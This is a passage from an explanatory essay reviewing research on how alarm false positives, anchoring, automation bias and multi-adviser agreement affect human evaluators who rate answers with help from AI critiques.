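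Many participants in the Bliss study used probability matching, responding to about the same share of alarms as are true. If 80% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who responds to all of them is right 80% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 80% is right only 68% of the time. About 10% of the participants responded to every alarm or to none, which is the better policy when there is no way to check whether an alarm is true.

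Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 participants in total. Participants worked on several simulated tasks at once, and an alarm system helped them with one, a quality-control task. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

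If nine warnings in ten are false and responding takes effort, it may be reasonable to ignore them all, including the true one. A designer who adds low-precision warnings may therefore get no benefit from the true ones, even when people behave sensibly. Alert fatigue, best known from hospitals, is a separate problem.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

False alarms and misses can affect people in different ways. The distinction between compliance and reliance on silence, which alarm researchers simply call reliance, comes from Joachim Meyer's 2001 and 2004 papers. An evaluator complies when they lower a rating because of a critique of the second paragraph, and relies on silence when they skip the third paragraph because no critique mentions it.

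In principle, compliance should depend only on how often warnings are true, and reliance only on how often the absence of a warning is correct. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). The experiment also appeared in a journal in 2007.

The 32 participants were students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control. They also watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The range changed at the start of each 30-second trial. After 20 practice trials, they did 80 real ones, and the gauge went out of range in half of those.

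One group had no help, and the other three each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
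|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

People with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring it. But they took about four times as long to respond as people with the perfect aid, probably because they were checking the gauge first. Their checking was imperfect, since they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Using 35% instead of the original 20% in the break-even rule raises the required chance from 0.30 to 0.39.

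Misses did not reduce compliance. People with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms as quickly as people with the perfect one. They rightly stopped assuming that nothing was wrong when the aid was silent, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

Unexpectedly, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses mainly reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so people using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well people tracked with the joystick before any alarm or failure, since watching the gauge would make their tracking worse. The average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Even on trials where the aid correctly gave no alarm, people who had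 received false alarms tracked significantly worse than people with the perfect aid.

An earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had suggested the same thing. Participants flew a simulated drone with an aid that was 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze toward the gauges and away from their other tasks.

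The gauge experiment was small, with about eight people in each group, and the difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance. The false-alarm-prone aid also gave 72 alerts and the miss-prone aid only eight, so some of the harm may have come from the number of interruptions rather than from their being false. Dixon and colleagues raised this possibility. They also suggested that false alarms damage trust in the whole system more than misses do because they are easier to notice.

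Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, reduced both problems. Their 60 participants looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In the assisted rounds, a cue appeared before every grid. A red cue meant that a 3 was probably there, and a green cue meant that it probably was not. People learned after each grid whether they had been right, so wrong red cues and wrong green cues were equally visible. When 95% of red cues were correct, people used the green cues as a reason to expect no 3. When only 75% of red cues were correct, they gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. Errors in the green cues had no such effect on how people responded to the red ones. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, reported the same asymmetry in response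 times, but not in people's own estimates.

Other studies disagree about whether misses or false alarms are worse. Schuler's 2024 dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people were more sensitive to misses. Their unchecked compliance with alarms dropped by about 25% when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%, but their unchecked reliance on silence dropped by as much when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. Schuler also describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots did better with an aid that produced four false alarms for each miss than with one that produced equal numbers of both.

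Relying less on the critic's silence may even help an evaluator. In the gauge experiment, this was harmful because watching the gauge took attention from the joystick, and the aid never missed a failure anyway. But an evaluator's main job is to examine the answer. When 30 of 100 answers are flawed, the illustrative critic stays silent about 62, and six of those are flawed. False alarms would do some good if they made the evaluator read those 62 more carefully. The loss of compliance is harder to justify because it affects valid critiques the evaluator has already been shown.

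### The 70% threshold

The best-known number in this field is a reliability of 0.70, below which an imperfect aid seemed more likely to hurt than to help. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons, from 20 studies by Schuler's count, between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had helped significantly, hurt significantly or made no clear difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 0.70, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 0.77.

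The synthesis does not support requiring critiques to have a precision of at least 70%, because its threshold applies to reliability, the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including correct silences. The illustrative critic is right about 80% of flawed answers and 80% of sound ones, so it gets 80% of cases right whatever the base rate. It therefore passes the threshold even when its precision is 31%.

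The threshold is also less certain than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, rechecked it for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They dropped studies without a proper comparison, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of a score for statistical significance. This left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The new line crossed zero at 0.65, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.39 to 0.72.

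Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. The same research group conducted both, with similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold.

They also looked for a link between an aid's precision and its benefit, but found no reliable one. In a visual search study by St. John and Manes, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, yet people did much better with it than without it. In a baggage-screening study by Wiegmann and colleagues, people benefited from an aid whose alerts were true 47% of the time. A higher false-alarm rate seemed to go with less benefit, but the trend reversed when the researchers removed four influential comparisons.

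In their data, all the harm occurred in experiments where people had several tasks to do at once. In the 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only one, people always did better on average with the aid, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The aids in those comparisons were all at least 67% reliable, so the results don't show what a worse aid would do. Still, reading an answer and its critiques is more like a single task, such as baggage screening, than like flying a drone while watching its gauges.

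A critic's reliability is also hard to define. The aircraft software's reliability was well above the threshold when Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, but below the threshold when they counted none. The same ambiguity applies to a critic, which could object to any sentence in a long answer. Counting each sentence it rightly leaves alone would make almost any critic look reliable. Precision does not have this problem, because it depends only on the critiques that appear.

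### Underuse of good aids

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found that people don't make good use of an aid even when it is nearly always right, which suggests that false alarms are not the main obstacle. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether an image made of blue and orange dots had more blue or more orange. The task was difficult because the split was 52% to 48%. On some trials, an aid gave its verdict first. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it.

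People were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answer on every trial. Their *d′* rose by 0.54 with the aid. It would have risen by a further 0.29 if each person had followed whichever was better, the aid or their own judgment. The best possible combination of the two would have added about 1.00 to what people achieved.

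In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. People could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they seem to have ignored the number, since they gained just as much from the verdict alone. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference. This suggests that putting a confidence score beside each critique may not help evaluators sort a long list.

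*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgments and the worst one did not. Yet people's use of the worst aid was closest to optimal, because giving it little weight was nearly right. They wasted more of the potential benefit of the better aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that people combined their judgments with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs with each other.

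People also underused the cues in the digit search. With the better cues, they reached a *d′* of 2.39 in their last round, but they would have reached 3.03 by following the cues blindly. With the worse cues, they reached 1.46, compared with a possible 1.93.

These results weaken the case for short lists but don't overturn it. Removing doubtful critiques is certain to leave out some real flaws, and designers do it in the hope that evaluators will pay more attention to the critiques that remain. People did gain more from better aids, which partly supports that hope. But evaluators did not reliably act on critiques even when the critic was right 93% of the time, so a designer who cuts recall to reach that precision may gain less than the arithmetic implies.

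### Warnings that can be checked

The main reply to the argument from alarms is that a written critique, unlike a buzzer, gives reasons, so an evaluator can judge it on its merits without knowing how often the critic is right.

The later experiments by Manzey and colleagues support it. In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, though this took time away from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms than in the first experiment, where they could not check. The improvement persisted in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. But when the researchers increased the workload in the fourth experiment by adding another task, Schuler reports, participants went back to ignoring alarms.

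Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies suggests that people also decide sensibly when to check. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, people accepted about seven percentage points more of them without checking and checked about five points fewer. Once about 70% of alarms were true, people accepted them unchecked more often than they checked them. Only three of the studies reported how often people checked, so the 70% figure is a rough estimate. It describes when people choose to check, so its closeness to the 0.70 from the earlier synthesis does not confirm that aids become harmful below that level.

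People don't always recognize a false warning, even when they can check it. Participants in the gauge experiment could look at the gauge after every alarm, but they still accepted a third of the false ones. The gauge was hard to read, and they also had to control a joystick. Some critiques are just as hard to verify, like the code comments that took an engineer at OpenAI an hour to investigate. A false critique can also be more convincing than a bare alarm because it gives a reason, and the experiment didn't measure how often evaluators accept false critiques.

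Under the break-even rule, whether a critique is worth showing depends heavily on how easily the evaluator can check it. Suppose a critique says that an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the correct year is in a document on the same screen. Evaluators might accept such a critique only 5% of the time when it is false, at a reading cost of 0.2. With *B*, *C* and *m* as before, it is worth showing if its chance of being valid is above 0.11. Now suppose a critique says that a medical answer relies on the wrong statistical test. If evaluators accept half of the false critiques of this kind, at a reading cost of 1, the chance has to be above 0.54. A critic with a precision of 31% should therefore show the treaty critique and hold back the statistical one. Choosing critiques by how easily the evaluator can check each one would work better than setting a fixed limit on their number.

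## The case for protecting the evaluator's own judgment

Supporters of a third view worry less about missed flaws or tired evaluators than about the critic's influence on the evaluator. However many critiques a designer shows, the evaluator reads them before giving their own judgment, and an evaluator who adopts the critic's opinion no longer provides an independent check.

An independent rating can be useful even if it is less accurate than the critic's. Suppose the critic gives the right verdict on 90 answers in 100 and an unaided evaluator on 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 answers, including eight of the critic's ten mistakes, and somebody can then review those 26. If the evaluator copies the critic, the evaluator's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the two never disagree, so a reviewer can't use disagreements to find the critic's ten mistakes.

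Psychologists have studied two ways in which an evaluator could end up copying a critic without meaning to, anchoring and automation bias.

### How anchoring works

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

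Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts from the anchor, moves toward a more plausible value and stops too soon. This can also happen when people produce the anchor themselves. Given five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, people gave a median answer of 512. When the sequence ran from 8 down to 1, the first few products were larger and the median answer was 2,250. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

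The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed another explanation in the 1990s, based on selective recall. To decide whether the percentage is above or below 65, a person considers whether it could be 65. This brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as the large number of African countries. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate comes out high.

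Either process could affect an evaluator. Suppose a critic gives an answer 3 out of 7 when it deserves 6. An evaluator who starts from 3 might notice some strengths, raise the rating to 4 and stop there because 4 seems defensible. Selective recall can happen even when the critique includes no rating. An evaluator who reads that an answer is badly organized looks for badly organized passages, and most long answers contain one. More time and effort should make evaluators less likely to stop adjusting too soon, but may not reduce selective recall if they spend the time collecting more evidence for the critique.

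A critique, unlike the number on the wheel, may be true, so a lower rating after reading one is not in itself a sign of anchoring. To measure anchoring, a researcher has to know how far the critique should have moved the rating. This is clearest when the critique is known to be false, because it should not move the rating at all.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction or warning, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

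*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment. The 80 student participants used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

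The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
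| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the other figures in its column, since people without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. People with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

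Over the whole session, people with the aid did better than people without it, gaining about 11 correct responses and losing about six. Skitka and colleagues reported that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

Participants with the aid did not trust it blindly, and estimated its accuracy at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility tended to make more.

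Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to do. Neither telling people they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no significant effect on errors of omission.

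In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias in terms of attention. When an aid is usually right, busy people turn their attention to other tasks and check the raw information less often, so they miss the aid's next failure. People can also look straight at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking in what it shows. According to the review, both experts and beginners are vulnerable, and instructions to be careful don't prevent the problem.

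People also save effort when they have only one task, as most evaluators do. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work, and paying them for good performance had no effect. A review form that the critic has already filled in, like the one McAleese and colleagues used, creates a similar temptation, because leaving a comment in place takes less work than rewriting it.

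### Computer prompts in breast screening

Readers of mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. Some have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that flags areas as suspicious. Like critiques, these flags point to something the reader can examine, but they come without reasons.

A British trial had 50 readers examine 180 mammogram cases, once with computer prompts and once without. On average, the prompts had no significant effect on accuracy. The tool missed too few cancers in that trial to show what happens when it fails. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, in which the tool had marked the right area in only 10 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers from the trial saw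 these cases with prompts. They recalled surprisingly few of the cancers, so the researchers showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers.

| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
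| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for cancers with no marks, which fits errors of omission. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without prompts recalled 54%.

Much of the difference may be a change in strictness. Readers with prompts recalled fewer patients of every kind, including healthy ones. The average rates of correct decisions imply a *d′* of about 1.3 with prompts and 1.5 without, and a *c* of about 0.6 with prompts and 0.3 without. The higher *c* means that readers with prompts needed stronger evidence before recalling a patient. In the same way, a critic that often raises no objection could make evaluators too lenient, whereas the usual worry is that critiques make them too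 strict.

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. This is an important weakness in the comparison, since the readers with prompts may simply have been more reluctant to recall patients. Those readers did no better even on the cancers the tool had marked correctly, which is hard to explain only by misplaced trust in the tool when it marked nothing.

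Some readers had not noticed how poor the tool's output was. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire, and four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. It had missed two-thirds, up from about 30%. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Even careful readers can miss a cancer this way. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, described several other causes of missed cancers. Readers who have to explain away many false prompts may run short of time to search the rest of the image. They may also learn, correctly, that an image with no prompts is usually healthy, and search it less thoroughly. Or they may notice a doubtful spot and let it pass because the tool did not mark it. Since a screening program can recall only a limited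 number of patients, it may even be reasonable for readers with a good tool to require stronger evidence when there is no prompt, but they will still miss some cancers they would have caught without the tool.

Prompts may also affect strong and weak readers differently. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the British trial, in which the same readers had seen every case with and without prompts. They ranked readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without prompts, and ranked cancers by how many readers missed them. With prompts, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, with an uncertainty range of 3.4 to 25.7 points.

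Without prompts, the strongest readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the weaker readers 29%, while the tool marked 27% correctly. The drop of 14.5 points would therefore bring the strongest readers down to about the tool's level. If expert evaluators respond to machine critiques in the same way, those who are best at judging difficult answers could lose the most accuracy.

The result for strong readers is tentative because it rests on six people and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the data. People selected for an unusually good performance also tend to do less well the next time, with or without prompts, but Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to account for much of the result.

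### A score that was too harsh

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates the influence of an AI from that of any second opinion, which neither the flight task nor the mammography studies can do. The preregistered experiment varied only the stated source of the opinion. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the score, and the others read that an AI grading system had.

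The score was always wrong by three points. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. A list beside the exercise showed the teacher which answers were right. The teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair score.

| Average distance from the fair score | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI |
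|---|---|---|
| Proposed score too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Proposed score too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

For the harsh score, the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient score, the label made no significant difference.

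A critic's false alarms also push evaluators toward harsher judgments. If the result carries over, evaluators will correct the critic least where it most often misleads them. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reported experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task and found no evidence that the type of error an AI made, false alarms or misses, affected how readily people followed it. Those participants had no particular reason to think one error was worse than the other, whereas teachers may have views about harsh and lenient marking.

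The label's effect was also small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. Teachers who saw a harsh score from a colleague still ended up 1.39 points from the fair score, although they could have found the fair score by counting the correct answers. Anchoring on the proposed 5 probably explains part of that distance. But every teacher saw a score before grading, and some may have had their own reasons for departing from a simple count.

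Goulas and colleagues suggested that teachers left the harsh score unchanged because they thought the AI was competent and responsible for its decision. This explanation is uncertain because teachers gave their opinion of the grader only after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

Researchers often collect several ratings of each answer and average them. This works well when evaluators make unrelated mistakes, because ratings that are too high tend to cancel ratings that are too low. But a critic can lead all the evaluators to make the same mistake, which averaging doesn't remove.

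Suppose the corrected Moon answer deserves 6 out of 7. Five evaluators without critiques rate it 5, 7, 6, 5 and 7, an average of 6. Five others see the false alarm about the landing date and rate it 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.4. The second group agree with each other more, so a researcher who treated agreement as a sign of quality would prefer their ratings.

More generally, suppose unaided ratings miss the right value by about 1 point, in directions that vary from person to person. With a critic, the personal part of the error shrinks to 0.6 points, but the critic's own mistake moves everyone who rates the same answer by another 0.6 points in the same direction. If *n* people rate the answer, the typical error of their average is

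- without the critic, √(1/*n*)
- with the critic, √(0.36/*n* + 0.36).

| Evaluators per answer | Typical error without the critic | Typical error with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Here the critic makes each evaluator more accurate, but it makes the average rating less accurate once an answer has two or more evaluators. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between people, so the error never falls below 0.6, however many evaluators there are. A study that tested people one at a time would find that the critic helped, even if the company using it averaged five ratings per answer.

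Training a model on the ratings has a similar limitation. With thousands of ratings, the model can average out scattered mistakes. But if a critic regularly objects to a harmless feature, such as informal wording, and evaluators accept the objection, the model will learn that informal answers are worse.

There is some evidence that people who use the same machine pick up the same errors from it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave misleading advice about one type of pattern. They made errors mostly on that type and almost none on the others. In the mammography study, at least 18 of the 20 readers with prompts missed seven of the nine cancers that the tool left unmarked, though some of those were probably invisible. The tool also tended to fail on the cancers that people found difficult, so it helped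 least with the cases where readers most needed help.

### When influence is the purpose

The main objection to this view is that critiques are supposed to influence evaluators. A critique that changed nobody's mind would be useless, and a valid one should move all evaluators in the same direction. On this account, influence does harm only when the critique is wrong.

Unaided evaluators can also share a mistake. Suppose five contractors voted on each summary in the Saunders study, and each independently had the study's 27% chance of finding the planted flaw without critiques, or its 45% chance with them. A majority would find the flaw in about 13% of summaries without critiques and 41% with them. Averaging judgments doesn't help when nearly everyone overlooks a flaw, but a valid critique can correct all the evaluators at once.

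The Moon example can be used to weigh the benefits of critiques against their harms. Suppose five unaided evaluators give the original answer, with its swapped astronauts, an average of 6 when it deserves 3, and a valid critique lowers the average to 3.5, reducing the error by 2.5 points. The false critique about the date increased the error in the corrected answer's average by 1.6 points. If these two effects are typical, critiques make the averages more accurate as long as more than 39% of them are valid. If evaluators resisted false critiques well enough to halve the harm, that threshold would fall to 24%.

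People can also give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. An evaluator reading critiques could make the second mistake too. If the same ambiguous sentence misleads both the evaluator and a critic, they have only one reason between them to doubt the answer, but the evaluator may count it as two.

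The reply is persuasive when somebody knows how often the critic is right. That is hard to learn from the ratings of evaluators who have read its critiques, because a false critique that persuades them will look valid. Some ratings therefore have to come from people the critic has not influenced.

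## Whether more critics and more agreement improve accuracy

The most direct test of how the number of critiques affects accuracy would give some evaluators one critique of each answer and others four or eight, then compare their verdicts with a known truth. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Saunders and colleagues came closest by comparing one critique with eight, but they used human quality ratings instead of a known truth.

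A better test could use the pairs of working and failing programs that McAleese and colleagues collected. Researchers could show evaluators zero, one, four or eight critiques of each program and check their verdicts against the results of the program's automatic tests. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments in which several AI systems advise one person.

### What additional critics find

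More critics find more flaws. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

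The other systems therefore found 22 errors that the best one had missed. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unknown how many the other systems raised in finding those 22. The experiment also did not test whether a person reading the combined list would have recognized the 22 as real errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did count false alarms, using papers with no planted errors. When the researchers gave the model GPT-5.5 a more structured prompt, its objections to machine-learning papers fell from 131 to 69. The number that a panel of judges considered clearly false fell only from 12 to 9, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Removing critiques lowers the false share only if those removed are false more often than those kept, and this prompt had mostly removed general comments, which were rarely wrong. Across the leading systems, the panel judged 3% of general comments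 false, compared with 30% of objections to the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the number of AI advisers and measured accuracy against known outcomes. Their 260 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions in one of three tasks. They predicted whether an American described in 1990s census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again.

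For every prediction, the participant

1. read a short profile, made a first prediction and rated their confidence in it
2. saw the advisers' predictions one after another, each with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features each explanation mentioned
3. made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by checking a series of features in the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, based on the three features that influenced the prediction most. Each participant had one, three or five advisers throughout, and each combination of task and panel size had 26 to 32 participants.

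Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. Three advisers helped more than one did on two of the three tasks. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, a difference of about one and a half predictions in 50. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result came close to significance.

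The fourth and fifth advisers added no measurable benefit, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small one. It gives little reason to think that five advisers are worse than three.

Participants also gained less from the panels than they could have. On income, participants with one adviser did about as well as if they had copied it every time. On dating, the median participant with three advisers would have done slightly better by copying any one of them. If the advisers had made their mistakes independently, the majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. The real majorities were probably less accurate, because the advisers were trained on the same 500 cases and would have shared some errors.

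### Unanimous and divided panels

The advisers' level of agreement mattered more than their number. The table covers only panels of three, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Switched to a correct majority, panel unanimous | Switched to a correct majority, panel split 2–1 | Kept a correct first answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct first answer, panel split 2–1 |
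|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people gave up a correct answer 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, almost as often as they adopted the right answer when all three were right. On the other two tasks, they followed a unanimous panel at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Unanimity made people much more likely to follow the panel but hardly better at judging when to follow it. The percentages are rough because many participants saw few cases of each kind.

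Following a unanimous panel was still sensible overall. Unanimous advisers were usually right, and people's accuracy rose after unanimous advice on reoffending and dating. On income, their accuracy was already high. Unanimous advice did harm only when every adviser made the same mistake, which is also when an independent human judgment is most useful.

With five advisers, a single dissenter made a difference on two of the tasks.

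| Switched from their first answer to the majority's | Unanimous | Split 4–1 | Split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

The drop from unanimous to 4–1 was statistically significant for reoffending and dating but not for income. On reoffending, one dissenter cut the rate at which people adopted a correct majority answer from 68% to 35%. Among people who initially disagreed with the majority, final accuracy was 67% after unanimous advice and 37% after a 4–1 split. Across all cases, 4–1 advice still improved accuracy on all three tasks. After a 3–2 split, people were no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

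Tsuchiya and Baba attributed the 3–2 result to confusion and hesitation, and participants' confidence did fall after such splits on income and reoffending. But the researchers let the level of agreement vary with the profile instead of assigning it. The profiles that split the advisers 3–2 were probably the hardest, so the majority's advice may have been of little use. The same problem affects the comparison between unanimous and divided panels of three. A cleaner experiment would show different people the same profile with different levels of agreement.

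Extra opinions may help more if people see them only on request. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) let people ask for a second opinion on an AI's recommendation. This reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, as long as the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers suspected that people asked more often when the AI was wrong, and that second opinions which mostly agreed with the AI rarely misled people when it was right.

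### Informational and normative conformity

People can follow a majority for two reasons. In informational conformity, they take agreement as evidence that the majority is right. In normative conformity, they go along with the group to be accepted or to avoid the discomfort of standing apart. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, participants heard everyone else in a group give the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and they went along with it in 37% of trials. Because the question was easy, normative conformity probably explains much of this.

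Why people follow a majority matters for accuracy, because evidence can improve a judgment but social pressure can do so only by luck. Participants in the panel experiment described both. One wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while another thought the majority was more likely to be correct. On average, participants in the six groups with several advisers reported little pressure, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched to the majority more often in only one of those groups, and people who thought the AI more intelligent did so in two. With this many comparisons, some of these links could be due to chance.

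In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba tried to make the three advisers seem more like a social group by giving them photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. The 88 new participants were no more accurate than people with the plain advisers, and they followed the advice about as often. If social pressure had been a major cause of the conformity, the faces and names should have increased it.

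So a plain list of critiques probably exerts little social pressure, but evaluators may still treat its length as evidence. How much the length should count depends on where the critiques came from. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many AI agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents expressing an opinion may have nothing to do with its accuracy.

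### Critiques all push the same way

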